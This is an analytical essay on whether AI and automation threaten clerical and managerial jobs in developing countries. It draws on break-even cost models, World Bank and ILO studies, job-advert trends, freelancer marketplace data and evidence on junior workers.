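Clerks score higher than managers on two measures that cover different things, and in poorer countries the gap widens on one and narrows on the other. Lewandowski and colleagues measure total exposure, which is how relevant AI is to a job, whether it would replace the worker or help her. Analysis, writing and computer work all raise that score, so a manager who does less of them is less exposed. Caunedo and colleagues measure routine work, which matters for automation, particularly by software that follows fixed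 rules.

Managers with lower total exposure may also benefit less from AI. Gmyrek and colleagues think generative AI can help workers mainly with analytical tasks. A manager who spends her day supervising deliveries and checking a cash book has fewer reports and forecasts for AI to speed up, so she may gain less from it than a manager in a rich country, even with the same software.

Extra routine work could expose a manager to AI as well as to accounting software, because AI can also follow written rules. An index built from abilities and office habits such as email would barely measure this exposure, so its low scores for managers in poorer countries are weak evidence that their routine work is safe from automation.

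The routine-work finding suggests that the *Global Automation Atlas* overstates the gap in automation exposure between clerks and managers in poorer countries. Garg, Crosta and Baier estimate that technology could do 42% of clerks' tasks and 16% of managers' tasks in low-income countries, but they assume that both groups do the tasks in American job descriptions. If managers there keep more of the records themselves, their true share is higher than 16%. If clerks spend more time carrying and filing paper, their share may be lower than 42%. If the true figures were, say, 22% for managers and 38% for clerks, the gap would shrink from 26 to 16 points, and clerks would still be much more exposed. The surveys support the direction of this correction better than its size, because they don't record which of a manager's tasks follow rules that software could apply.

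## Do low wages and poor connectivity protect clerical jobs?

Low pay protects clerks in small firms in poorer countries, because software that could do their work may still cost more than they do. It protects clerks much less in banks and ministries, which handle a great deal of paperwork. Paper records and unreliable connections could also delay automation, but poor connectivity protects clerks very little.

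### When automation pays

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, compare two ways of completing a task that takes a person one hour. The firm can pay the hourly wage, w. Or it can pay c for AI and also pay someone to check and correct the result, which takes a fraction v of an hour. It automates the task if

c + v × w ≤ w, which is the same as c ≤ (1 − v) × w

Both methods have to deliver work of the same quality, so c includes the cost of failed attempts. If v is 0.1, a firm that pays $24 an hour would spend up to $21.60 on AI for the task, and one that pays $2 an hour would spend up to $1.80.

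This condition includes only running costs. Before AI can prepare invoices, someone has to connect it to the firm's accounts and price lists, test it and train the staff. Esposito and Zhang assume that established firms have already done this work. If a firm hasn't, its savings, discounted for the time they take to arrive, must also cover these setup costs.

The fixed cost creates a break-even volume. Suppose an invoice takes h hours of a clerk's time, AI costs m per invoice and integration costs F a year. Automation then pays once the firm sends more than N* invoices a year:

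N* = F / ((1 − v) × w × h − m)

In this illustrative example, two building-materials firms, one in a high-wage country and one in a low-wage country, each need 15 minutes of a clerk's time to process an invoice. The clerk costs the firm $24 an hour in the first country and $2 in the second. AI costs 5 cents per invoice in both, and checking its work takes a tenth of the clerk's original time. Integration costs $12,000, which each firm wants to recover in three years, so F is $4,000.

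| | High-wage country | Low-wage country |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's time per invoice | $6.00 | $0.50 |
| AI per invoice | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Checking per invoice | $0.60 | $0.05 |
| Saving per invoice | $5.35 | $0.40 |
| Break-even invoices per week | 14 | 192 |
| The same, if the AI is free | 14 | 171 |
| The same, if the AI is free but the records are on paper | 23 | 272 |
| The same, if AI costs 5 cents and integration only $300 a year | 1 | 14 |

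A full-time clerk can prepare 160 invoices a week at this pace. The high-wage firm breaks even at fewer than 16 a week, while the low-wage firm needs more than 160. Making the AI free barely changes the result, because the low-wage firm saves too little on each invoice to recover the cost of integration.

Paper records raise the threshold again. In the third break-even row, someone spends five minutes per invoice photographing the delivery note and correcting what the software misread. A shop that sends 20 invoices a week would then keep preparing them by hand even in the high-wage country, although the AI is free.

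Interest payments and a clerk's other duties could raise the thresholds. A firm that has to borrow the $12,000 at 20% interest needs to save about $5,700 a year, which lifts the low-wage threshold from 192 to 274. The firm also saves money only if it pays for fewer hours. If the clerk also answers the phone and receives customers, her employer may need her all day even if she prepares few invoices.

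### How much protection low pay gives

The same equation gives the wage below which a clerk is cheaper than the machine:

w* = (m + F/N) / ((1 − v) × h)

For a firm with 160 invoices a week, enough work for one clerk, the break-even wage w* is $2.36 an hour, so a clerk who costs $2 keeps her work. For an organisation with ten times as many invoices, w* is 44 cents, so it would automate even if its clerks accepted $1 an hour instead of $2. Low pay therefore protects a clerk who works alone much better than one in a billing department.

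Public institutions in middle-income countries automated clerical work on a large scale before generative AI existed. The World Bank's *World development report 2016* (2016) describes how electronic budgeting at the Indonesian Treasury changed the jobs of around 5,000 of its 8,000 staff, who had processed payments and managed cash. Automation at Pakistan's central bank made 3,000 of 12,000 employees redundant, and the bank used the savings to raise the pay of those who stayed. Both institutions also reorganised in other ways, so neither case isolates the effect of wages. But they show that clerks in a large organisation can lose their work to ordinary software where wages are well below those in rich countries.

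Research on American firms confirms that volume matters. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) studied 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting images or documents, in which computer vision might replace some human work. They surveyed 3,778 workers and experts to find out how accurate each task needs to be, and estimated the cost of training a model to that level. Each step towards perfect accuracy costs more than the last, so a firm often does best to automate only part of a task and leave the difficult cases to people.

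Measured by pay, only about 11% of these tasks were worth automating for a single firm. The share rose sharply when Li and colleagues assumed that one system served every firm with the same task, because the firms then shared the development cost. These estimates use American wages. A firm in a poorer country, where wages are lower, would find even fewer tasks worth automating if it faced the same development costs.

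The 11% figure is less relevant to invoices, though, because general-purpose models can now read documents without a firm training its own. Most of the remaining cost is fitting the model into the firm's work, which suppliers are trying to make cheaper by selling AI inside accounting packages. If they cut the cost of integration to $300 a year, as in the last row of the table, the low-wage firm breaks even at 14 invoices a week, the same as the high-wage firm did when integration cost $4,000 a year.

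Part of the integration cost may also fall with local wages. If a local technician does all the work of connecting the software, and her pay is as low relative to rich countries as the clerk's, the integration cost F falls in proportion to the clerk's wage w. If the AI itself is free, the break-even volume would then be the same in both countries. So low wages protect clerks only to the extent that employers must pay world prices for software, equipment and expert help.

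Employment law can weaken the protection that low wages offer, because the labour cost w includes everything an employer pays to employ someone. Garg and colleagues cite evidence from Brazil that stricter enforcement against informal hiring raised the effective cost of labour, especially for less productive firms. They hypothesise that bringing informal firms into the formal economy could therefore give those firms more reason to replace workers, if labour costs rise faster than productivity.

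### A delay in the 2016 estimates

In 2016 the World Bank estimated that, from a purely technological standpoint, two-thirds of jobs in developing countries could be susceptible to automation in the coming decades, compared with 50% to 60% in the United States and Europe. It weighted Frey and Osborne's probabilities for each occupation by employment, then calculated a second, lower set of figures that allowed for the time poorer countries had taken to adopt earlier technologies.

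Ethiopia had one of the largest reductions, from an unadjusted share of 85% (Edwards, 2016, *What can developing countries do to prepare for the automation shift?*) to an adjusted share of 45% (Brookings, *May Day and the future of labor in Africa*). Edwards reported unadjusted shares of 77% for China and 69% for India. The shares for the OECD's mostly rich members changed much less, so some African countries ended up with lower shares than OECD members.

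The report attributed the difference to lower wages and slower adoption, but its calculation includes only the adoption lag. Low wages affect the result only to the extent that they slowed the spread of earlier machines, so the gap between 85% and 45% doesn't show how much of the protection comes from low pay.

A lag only postpones automation, and some of the delay that the World Bank allowed for in 2016 has already passed. AI might spread faster than earlier technologies because people can use it on phones they already own, or more slowly if firms first have to replace their paper records.

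We can learn little about clerks from these national figures. Most Ethiopian workers farm, so the average could reach 85% only if Frey and Osborne's method rates much farm work as automatable. By contrast, agriculture has almost no exposure on the ILO's index of generative AI. The 2016 report's comparison of occupations shows the usual gap between clerks and managers. Secretaries and numerical clerks use digital technology and also do many tasks that it can take over, while managers use it heavily but are hard to replace with it.

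### Who is online?

Most AI services require an internet connection, so Gmyrek and colleagues combined the ILO's exposure scores with survey data on internet access in 49 countries, which have 43% of the world's workers. In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed to generative AI at some level, but only 10% of the people in those jobs have internet access, so just 1.2% of Malian workers are both exposed and connected. In Switzerland and Singapore, about a third of workers have exposed jobs, and all of them are online.

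The gaps are widest in jobs that AI might help with. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland have internet access, compared with 4.3% in Guinea-Bissau. For drivers of cars, taxis and vans, the figures are 100% and 7.8%. Across the 49 countries, 441.8 million workers have jobs in exposure levels 1 and 2, where the ILO expects augmentation, and 66.9 million of them (15%) have no internet access. Gmyrek and colleagues think the true gap is considerably larger, because they lack good data for many low-income countries.

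People whose jobs lean towards automation are much better connected. Low-income countries have few such jobs, but Gmyrek and colleagues find that most of them are already digital. In these countries, 72% of college graduates in jobs at exposure levels 3 and 4, which include most clerical occupations, have internet access. Workers in finance and business services are less likely to have internet access than their counterparts in rich countries, but more than two-thirds do.

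Gmyrek and colleagues call this pattern "small buffer, big bottlenecks". The buffer is the protection that a lack of internet access might give workers whose jobs software could take over. It is small because most of these workers are online. The bottleneck is the obstacle that a lack of access creates for workers whom AI could make more productive, and it is large because many of them are offline. If this is right, poorer countries may see job losses from generative AI before much gain in productivity.

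### Is a connection at home the right measure?

The surveys do not record whether workplaces have internet access. Those from Latin America and West Africa record whether households do. For the mostly rich countries covered by PIAAC, Gmyrek and colleagues used a question about devices people use outside work. They chose it because its result for Chile (97.2%) came closest to the household figure from another survey (97.4%). For 18 more countries, they used a model to predict access from workers' characteristics and national statistics. The model was right 83% of the time in countries where they could check it.

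Home internet access can understate or overstate a worker's access at work. A payroll clerk may have no connection at home but use an online system all day at the ministry. An office manager may have a smartphone but work in an office that keeps its accounts in ledgers, so a measure based on home access makes AI look more usable in that job than it is.

An earlier study by Gmyrek and two co-authors suggests the difference is large. It examined digital technology at work in Latin America and the Caribbean and found that nearly half of the jobs with augmentation potential lacked the access needed to benefit. That is about three times the 15% in the 49-country study, even though Latin America has better internet access than the poorest countries in that study. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different countries and the earlier one includes tools such as computers, but it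 suggests that measuring home access understates the bottleneck.

Home internet access is a better measure of exposure to augmentation than to automation. A shop manager with a phone can ask a chatbot to draft a letter to a supplier, even if the shop has no computer. But whether an invoice clerk loses her work depends on her employer's systems, not her home connection. Her employer could automate billing even if she has never been online, but might not be able to if the office still works on paper. The finding that exposed workers are connected is therefore evidence of only a small buffer against automation if their employers are connected too, which is likely for banks and large companies but less certain for small firms.

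Lack of electricity is a more basic limit on exposure. In *The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, Demombynes, Langbein and Weber (2025) note that less than half of the people in low-income countries have electricity and 27% use the internet. They combined household data on electricity with Felten, Raj and Seamans's exposure index and found that a lack of power limits exposure mainly among rural residents of low-income countries. Clerks work mostly in towns, so this protects few of them. In a World Bank blog post about the study, *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*, the researchers describe payroll clerks as highly exposed but expect slower effects wherever power or internet access is unreliable.

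### Software that needs no AI

Much of the technology that could replace clerks in the poorest countries does not need a fast connection or a language model. The *Global Automation Atlas*, by Garg and colleagues, groups tasks exposed to automation by the kind of technology that could do them. In the low-income group, software that follows fixed rules accounts for more than half of these tasks. Its share drops to about 40% in the lower-middle-income group and to roughly a quarter in rich countries. AI plays a material part in roughly 35% of exposed tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70% in the richest.

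An accounting package on one office computer can calculate and print bills offline. A missing connection therefore protects clerical jobs even less than the internet figures imply, at least against this older kind of automation. Fixed costs matter more than the connection, since the firm still has to buy the computer and enter its customers and prices. Someone also has to keep the data up to date.

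For work in general, local conditions remove much of the exposure that American scores imply in low-income countries. They remove 43.2% of the Atlas's task labels there, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries. These figures don't separate the effect of wages from that of connectivity, because Garg and colleagues asked the language model for a single judgement covering cost, reliability and equipment.

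In a statistical model of 68 countries, national income and internet use best predicted the share of tasks that technology could take over, followed by schooling and the quality of government. These variables rise and fall together, so the model can't show that connecting a country to the internet would by itself expose more work.

Garg and colleagues also compared the model's written reasons for labelling the same task as exposed in one country but not in another. The reasons for exposure often involved equipment, structured records and digital systems. Processing payments to suppliers, for example, was more exposed where invoices and approvals existed in a standard digital form. The reasons against exposure tended to involve scattered information, local knowledge and trust. Checking who owns a piece of land was harder to automate where it depended on what a local official knew than where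 the country had a formal register. Because a language model wrote these reasons, they are hypotheses about real offices, not observations. They are, however, consistent with the invoice example, in which paper records raised the threshold more than the price of AI did.

### Clerks or managers?

In the Atlas's figures, the barriers reduce clerks' and managers' exposure to automation by a similar number of percentage points. The share of exposed tasks falls from 86% in high-income countries to 42% in low-income countries for clerks, and from 59% to 16% for managers. That is a drop of about half for clerks and nearly three-quarters for managers.

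The cost condition suggests why these barriers protect managers more than clerks. A clerk prepares thousands of similar invoices a year, so a firm can spread the cost of integration over all of them. A manager may write one budget a year. If it takes her 40 hours at $8 an hour, the budget costs $320, and if checking the AI's version takes half as long, the firm saves at most $160 a year. It would need at least 25 years to recover $4,000 of integration costs. Saving an hour of a manager's time is worth more than saving an hour of a clerk's, but the small volume and the extra checking outweigh this.

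A manager could still write a budget faster with an ordinary chatbot, which needs no integration. Without an internet connection, she mostly loses that help and gains little protection. Shop managers, whom the ILO places in level 2, are the most likely to miss out, because connection gaps in poorer countries are worst in commerce.

Low pay best protects clerks who work alone in small firms with paper records. Such firms employ few clerks. Clerks in banks, ministries and large companies have much less protection, as do those in outsourcing firms, whose foreign clients can spread the cost of automation over far more work. Even in small firms, the protection depends on the price of integration. If a supplier charged $300 a year for software that could read photographed delivery notes at 5 cents each, the low-wage firm would break even at 25 invoices a week, with a clerk still spending five minutes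 on each piece of paper.

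## Have clerical jobs in developing countries begun to shrink?

Clerical jobs did not visibly shrink in developing countries when computers spread, at least up to about 2010. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employers in South Asia and China have advertised fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI, and foreign clients have bought much less work from freelancers in developing countries. It is unclear whether clerks have fared worse than managers, because the estimates group jobs by skill, pay or exposure to AI instead of by occupational level.

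### What computers did to clerks

In rich countries, clerks and factory workers hold many of the middle-wage jobs, and these jobs have lost ground to both better-paid and worse-paid work. Economists call this job polarisation. Maloney and Molina (2016), in *Are Automation and Trade Polarizing Developing Country Labor Markets, Too?*, cite Goos, Manning and Salomons, who found that middle-wage occupations lost an average of 8 percentage points of employment share in 16 European countries between 1993 and 2006. Maloney and Molina then looked for the same pattern in censuses from 13 rich countries and about 65 developing ones. For each major group of occupations they estimated

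L = β₁ × (rich country, 2000 or later) + β₂ × (developing country, 2000 or later) + γ

where L is either the logarithm of the number of people in the group or the group's share of all workers. Each bracket equals 1 if the description fits the census and 0 if it does not, and γ is a constant for each country. β₂ is therefore the average change within developing countries between the censuses before 2000 and the later ones. In the table, the changes in numbers are converted from logarithms to percentages, and the changes in share are in percentage points.

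| Major group | Number, rich countries | Number, developing countries | Share, rich countries | Share, developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | +21% | +84% | −1.0 | +0.9 |
| Managers | +103% | +100% | +2.9 | +0.5 |
| Professionals | +95% | +117% | +4.4 | +1.4 |
| Plant and machine operators | −4% | +102% | −4.5 | +0.6 |
| Farmers and fishery workers | −36% | −1% | −4.8 | −11.4 |

In rich countries, managers' share of employment rose while clerks' share fell, which fits the routine-task theory. In developing countries, both shares rose, clerks' slightly more than managers'. The change in clerks' share is too imprecise to distinguish from zero in either group of countries, as is the change in managers' share in developing countries. The number of clerks in developing countries rose by 84%, largely because employment grew in almost every occupation.

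Part of the rise in clerks' share of workers probably comes from people leaving farms. If farmers fell from 50% to 38.6% of workers, the average drop in the table, a clerical share of 4% would rise to 4.9% with clerks still making up the same proportion of non-farm workers. Clerks may therefore have only kept pace with other non-farm workers.

Maloney and Molina suggest several reasons why computers might have had less effect in developing countries. Many of these countries had few middle-wage jobs to lose. In Ghana, about 90% of the workforce was informal and worked in low-skilled services or artisanal trades. Firms also had less computer equipment. And companies in rich countries were moving routine work abroad, which could add clerical jobs in developing countries.

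The method could miss a recent decline, because it compares all censuses since 2000 with all earlier ones. If clerical work grew until 2005 and then began to fall, its average after 2000 could still be higher than before. The World Bank's 2016 report, which used labour force surveys, found instead that middle-skilled routine jobs had declined as a share of employment across the developing world, except in China, Ethiopia, Argentina and Nicaragua. But that category combined routine mental work with routine manual work, so losses in factories and workshops could account for the result even where clerical jobs were stable.

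In *Is Automation Labor-Displacing in the Developing Countries, Too?*, Maloney and Molina (2020) returned to census data and again found little evidence of polarisation or of automation displacing workers in developing countries. They confirmed both effects in rich countries.

### Job adverts since ChatGPT

Most countries take a census only every ten years, so economists studying generative AI use online job adverts instead. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* presents an analysis by Huang and colleagues of adverts in 84 economies, half of them high-income, between 2021 and 2025. After ChatGPT's release, adverts for jobs in which AI can more easily replace the worker fell in the high-income economies. In the other 42, the estimated fall was much smaller and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Even the fall in high-income economies was modest, since the chart of the estimates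 extends only to a fall of 8%.

The World Bank attributes the difference mainly to slower adoption. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had used ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. But software that runs a whole process, such as billing, threatens clerks' jobs more than chatbots do, because a firm that uses it may need fewer clerks. A clerk who asks a chatbot to draft a letter keeps her job.

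In a 2026 World Bank survey of formal firms with at least five workers, about 20% of those in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand had recently used a chatbot, compared with 34% in the United States. For AI agents or automated workflows, the kind of AI that could replace a clerk, the shares were 10% and 24%. American firms were therefore 2.4 times as likely to use these tools, a wider gap than the 1.7 times for chatbots.

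An average for 42 countries could hide losses in a few of them, and the World Bank finds losses in South Asia. It compared job adverts from 196,202 firms before and after ChatGPT's release. *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* (Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues, 2026) lists the data as adverts from India and other South Asian countries between early 2020 and the third quarter of 2025, collected by the company Lightcast. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of AI exposure was associated with a 1.6% fall in adverts. The fall was larger among firms with international ties, such as subsidiaries of multinationals, than among purely local firms.

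The World Bank also reports a much larger figure for South Asia, a fall of about 20% in monthly job adverts for the white-collar occupations that are most exposed to AI and that it can readily replace. The two figures are compatible because the smaller one describes a moderate difference in exposure across all jobs, while the larger one covers only the jobs at greatest risk.

Neither figure is an estimate for clerks. The 1.6% relies on an exposure index by Felten and colleagues, and an earlier version of that index ranks procurement clerks next to actuaries. The jobs behind the 20% probably include many clerks, but they may also include programmers, since the Canadian figures group programmers with most office staff. India has a very large software industry, so a drop in adverts for programmers could account for much of the fall.

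Liu, Wang and others studied job adverts in China from 2018 to 2024. According to the World Bank, they found that generative AI reduced hiring, especially for entry-level jobs, well-paid jobs and highly educated workers in larger and richer cities. Clerks are seldom among the best-paid or most educated staff, so this suggests that professional jobs were hit at least as hard as clerical ones.

A fall in job adverts also takes time to reduce the number of jobs. Suppose an office has 100 clerks, a fifth of them leave each year, and the employer normally advertises every vacancy. If it advertises 20% fewer posts, it hires 16 people instead of 20 and ends the year with 96 clerks, a fall of 4%. If it keeps hiring 16 a year, the number of clerks falls over several years, without dismissals, and settles at 80, because a fifth of 80 is 16.

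Job adverts also leave out work found through relatives or by asking at the door, which is common in poorer countries. The World Bank warns that the data are not fully representative of low- and middle-income countries. But the adverts probably cover banks, large companies and outsourcing firms, which employ many of the clerks most at risk.

The growth of the sectors most exposed to AI is consistent with the evidence from the adverts. The most exposed quarter of sectors gained between 1.1 and 2.5 percentage points of employment share per decade, but mostly before ChatGPT was released, and some may have lost clerks as they grew. If a country's banks grew from 100,000 workers to 130,000 while clerks fell from 40% of their staff to 30%, the number of clerks would fall from 40,000 to 39,000.

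### Freelancers who work for foreign clients

The largest losses appear in work that clients buy online, one task at a time. *Automation without Borders* (Betai and Chen, 2026) examines a marketplace where 91% of transactions cross a border. Most clients are in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom, and most freelancers are in developing countries, particularly South Asia.

Betai and Chen asked a GPT model how well generative AI could do the work behind each of more than 2,700 skills with minimal human input. They put the question 100 times for each skill and averaged the answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, typing scored 0.90 and software engineering 0.94, while soldering scored 0.29. They then compared how contracts changed in more and less exposed skills between January 2022 and December 2024. Allowing for fixed differences between skills and for changes that affected the whole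 marketplace in a given week, they estimated

change in log contracts after ChatGPT = −0.608 × E

where E is the skill's exposure. A change in logarithms converts to a percentage as e^(−0.608 × E) − 1. At the average exposure of about 0.65, contracts fell by about a third. Betai and Chen report declines of 34% in contracts, 35% in active freelancers and 43% in the total value of the work. One of their tables puts the fall in value at 53%, but that seems to be the change in logarithms (0.820 × 0.65 = 0.53), which converts to a fall of about 41%.

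These percentages compare an average skill with a hypothetical skill that AI cannot do at all. The estimated difference in contracts between two real skills, typing and soldering, is about 31%. The method also measures only how exposed skills did relative to others. If clients who saved money on typing spent some of it on less exposed work, the marketplace as a whole lost less than the estimates imply.

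The losses were concentrated among freelancers in developing countries, and Betai and Chen found no effect on those in rich ones. People who kept working got 37% fewer jobs, but each job paid 41% more on average. Together these changes imply that their earnings fell by about 11% (0.63 × 1.41 = 0.89), though Betai and Chen could not distinguish the change in earnings from zero. Most of the harm therefore seems to have fallen on people who stopped getting work. The top 1% of freelancers increased their share of jobs and earnings by 17 to 20 percentage points.

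Much of the affected work is clerical, since typing, copy typing, word processing and proofreading are all among the 25 most exposed skills. But that list also includes software engineering, web development and mathematics, and the results do not separate clerical skills from technical ones. The marketplace also provides little evidence about managers, because hardly anyone hires a manager by the task.

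Freelancers are also a poor guide to clerks in salaried jobs. A freelancer hired only to type has no work left once software can do the typing, whereas an invoice clerk who also chases payments and handles complaints still has those tasks. Fixed costs matter less to freelancers' clients, because a small business can replace a freelance typist with a chatbot without integrating it into other systems.

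Studies of other kinds of outsourcing have produced mixed results. According to the World Bank, Stapleton and O'Kane (2021) found that AI increased the services that companies buy from developing countries, because it made the companies more productive. Bastos and Nayyar (2026) found no measurable effect on American trade in services. The losses on one marketplace may therefore not extend to call centres and back offices, which sell complete services under longer contracts.

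### Call centres and back offices

Losses among salaried clerks would probably appear first in outsourcing firms, which employ clerks in large numbers. For *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?*, Bjurman Bergman and Wang (2025) interviewed representatives of 40 firms in the Philippines and Uzbekistan, along with 20 workers and 15 officials and other stakeholders. The Philippine firms included call centres and back offices with more than 30,000 staff. Most interviewees saw AI as a way to help workers rather than replace them, though they expected it to take over many simple tasks.

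The outsourcing firms reported that AI had displaced some workers, mainly junior and lower-skilled ones, but that the numbers were still modest. Their managers see changes before these appear in official statistics, but they also have a reason to play down job losses because they have to reassure staff and clients. Bjurman Bergman and Wang also note that in some economies, adverts for jobs in digital services had not recovered from a drop that followed ChatGPT's release. In the Philippines, they see signs in the adverts that firms are hiring fewer junior staff.

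Headcounts would be better evidence, but the published totals are not comparable over time. Bjurman Bergman and Wang put employment in the Philippine industry at 1.82 million, about 3.7% of all jobs, a figure that the Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines global success* (2025) repeated in December 2025. They count 1.6 million people in call centres, 250,000 in back offices, 190,000 in health care services and nearly 180,000 in IT. These add up to about 2.2 million, so the categories must overlap or come from different counts. The World Bank's 2026 report gives 1.3 million for business process outsourcing, but it uses a different definition, so the gap does not show that half a million jobs have been lost since 2025.

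India's figures don't show whether clerical jobs have shrunk either, because they combine programmers with call centre agents and back-office clerks. Bjurman Bergman and Wang put employment in the country's IT and business process industry at more than 5 million, and Betai and Chen put it at more than 4 million. Clerical jobs could fall by several hundred thousand while hiring of engineers kept the total steady.

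Growing demand can also hide the effect of AI on headcounts. In an experiment that the World Bank cites, customer service agents with an AI assistant handled 15% more work. If the work sent to Philippine call centres grows by 8% a year, about the rate at which the global outsourcing market has been growing, it will grow by 17% over two years. But if every agent handles 15% more, the firms need only about 1% more agents. No one loses a job, yet the country has about 13% fewer call centre jobs than it would have had without the assistant (1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.87), which is a small-scale example of the white-collar bypass.

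### Where are the managers?

Census data up to about 2010 separate clerks from managers. The estimates for generative AI in developing countries do not, as the table shows.

| Evidence | Coverage | Period | How the results group jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maloney and Molina | About 65 developing and 13 rich countries | Censuses before and after 2000 | Major groups, including clerks and managers |
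| Huang and colleagues, in the World Bank's report | 84 economies | 2021–25 | How easily AI can replace the worker |
| World Bank, South Asia | 196,202 firms | 2020–25 | Exposure to AI |
| Liu, Wang and others, in the World Bank's report | China | 2018–24 | Entry level, pay and education |
| Betai and Chen | One online marketplace | 2022–24 | Skills |

None of these studies can therefore show whether clerks' greater exposure has led to greater job losses than among managers. Grouping jobs by how easily AI can replace the worker comes closest, because most indices rank clerks high on that measure and managers low. But a fall in easily replaced jobs could still come from losses among translators or programmers rather than clerks. All the data on generative AI also end in 2025 or earlier, so they miss most of the effect of the AI agents that companies now use.

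In low- and middle-income countries in 2024, software developers, systems analysts and web developers accounted for 40% of job adverts that asked for AI skills. The ten occupations that the World Bank lists by name also include sales and marketing managers, but no clerical occupation. Employers therefore seem to want some managers who can work with AI, but few clerks who can. This is weak evidence about jobs, because an employer could ask for AI skills in every managerial advert while advertising fewer managerial posts. The numbers are also small, since such adverts were five times as common in high-income countries as in middle-income ones in early 2025.

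In the World Bank's 2026 survey, firms in the United States and in the six developing countries expected AI to raise their number of employees by 6% or 7% on average within three years. Few expected a decrease. These forecasts cover total employment, so a firm could expect to grow and still plan to replace its clerks with sales staff.

Researchers could make the comparison with existing data. The World Bank sorted the AI-skill adverts by detailed occupation, and researchers could use the same classification to count all adverts for invoice clerks and for administrative managers. But Lightcast sells the underlying records under licence, so other researchers cannot simply download them and check.

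### Interest rates, trade and the end of a hiring boom

The effect of ChatGPT on jobs is hard to isolate because of when it was released. The US Federal Reserve had begun to raise interest rates eight months earlier, in March 2022, and the surge in hiring that followed the first lockdowns was ending. Companies often cut spending on software projects, marketing and outside services when borrowing costs rise, and many of the workers in these areas are also highly exposed to AI.

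The studies partly allow for this by comparing exposed jobs with less exposed ones, which removes any shock that affects all jobs equally, but not one that affects exposed jobs more. Suppose adverts for an exposed job and an unexposed job both stood at 100 before the pandemic. By 2022 adverts for the exposed job had risen to 150 and adverts for the other to 110, and by 2024 both were back at 100. Adverts for the exposed job have fallen by 33% since 2022, and adverts for the other by 9%. A researcher who starts in 2022 would estimate that ChatGPT reduced adverts for exposed jobs by 27% relative to the others, although AI had no effect in this example.

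The starting date of the data therefore matters. The Chinese study begins in 2018, so it includes a normal period before the pandemic. The South Asian data begin in 2020, the 84-economy comparison in 2021 and the marketplace data in January 2022, near the height of the boom. Betai and Chen checked whether exposed and less exposed skills were already diverging before ChatGPT's release, but they had less than a year of data from that period.

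Other details of the marketplace data do suggest that AI played a part. After ChatGPT's release, clients offered larger budgets in the exposed skills, the average contract was worth more, and the tasks became more complex. Companies short of money would more likely have cut their budgets. Larger budgets for fewer, harder tasks suggest that clients were doing the simple work with software and paying people for the rest. The evidence that AI reduced demand for freelancers is therefore fairly strong, even if part of the fall of about a third has other causes.

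The South Asian evidence is more ambiguous. The World Bank says the fall was larger among internationally connected firms because multinationals can easily shift automated tasks across borders, while local firms have been slower to adopt AI. But internationally connected firms also depend most on foreign customers. If American companies cut spending because of high interest rates, Indian suppliers would cut job advertisements more than Indian firms that sell at home, with or without AI.

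Trade can also move clerical jobs without destroying them. If an American bank transfers its call centre from Manila to Cairo, the Philippines loses clerical jobs and Egypt gains them, and Philippine employment figures alone would look the same as if software had replaced the clerks. Comparisons that cover many developing countries avoid this problem, because Egypt's gain offsets the Philippine loss. A fall in Philippine clerical employment after 2022 would also need to be compared with the earlier trend, since clerks' share of Philippine workers had already stopped rising between 2015 and 2019.

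## Are junior workers more exposed than senior ones in the same occupation?

Evidence from Chinese job adverts and Philippine outsourcing firms suggests that employers have cut back most on beginners. The ILO's index cannot show why, because it gives a trainee invoice clerk the same score as a colleague with twenty years' experience. Evidence on seniority comes from payrolls, résumés and output records. In the United States, employment has fallen among young workers in exposed jobs but not among their older colleagues. Yet when a software company gave an AI assistant to its support staff, most of them in the Philippines, beginners' output rose most.

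### The beginner's share of the work

At the building-materials firm, the trainee codes deliveries and works out bills by following written steps. The experienced clerk knows whom to phone about a missing pallet and which discounts the director has agreed. She also checks the trainee's work and answers for it. The trainee relies on codified (written) knowledge, while the experienced clerk relies more on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. Language models learn from text, so they should replace codified knowledge more easily than tacit knowledge.

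Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, model this idea by having AI change the demand for junior workers in three ways. Suppose a firm needs 40 hours of junior work a week, and AI takes over tasks that used to fill 16 of them. AI also cuts the remaining 24 hours by a quarter, which saves another 6. With AI's help, juniors can take over 4 hours of work from senior colleagues. The firm now needs 22 hours of junior work, and it would have to send out about 80% more invoices to keep all its juniors busy. Senior workers lose the 4 hours, but Hosseini and Lichtinger assume that AI automates none of their tasks outright.

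### Young workers on American payrolls

The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. It covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month and sorts their occupations into fifths by exposure, using Eloundou and colleagues' scores. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the two most exposed fifths was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

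The first version of the study, from August 2025, reported a fall of 13%, using a model that allowed for shocks to individual firms. The simpler comparison gave 15% on the same data, so the gap has since widened by four points, not the six implied by the 13% figure.

The table shows how employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations changed relative to the least exposed fifth, in percentage points. The last column adjusts for the share of graduates in each occupation.

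| Age | No adjustment | Adjusted for education |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Only the youngest group's figures differ clearly from zero, and the adjusted one only barely does. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, according to Anthropic's usage data. A one-standard-deviation increase in that kind of use went with a 10% fall in employment at ages 22 to 25 and a 4% fall at 26 to 30. For workers over 30, the link was too weak to distinguish from zero.

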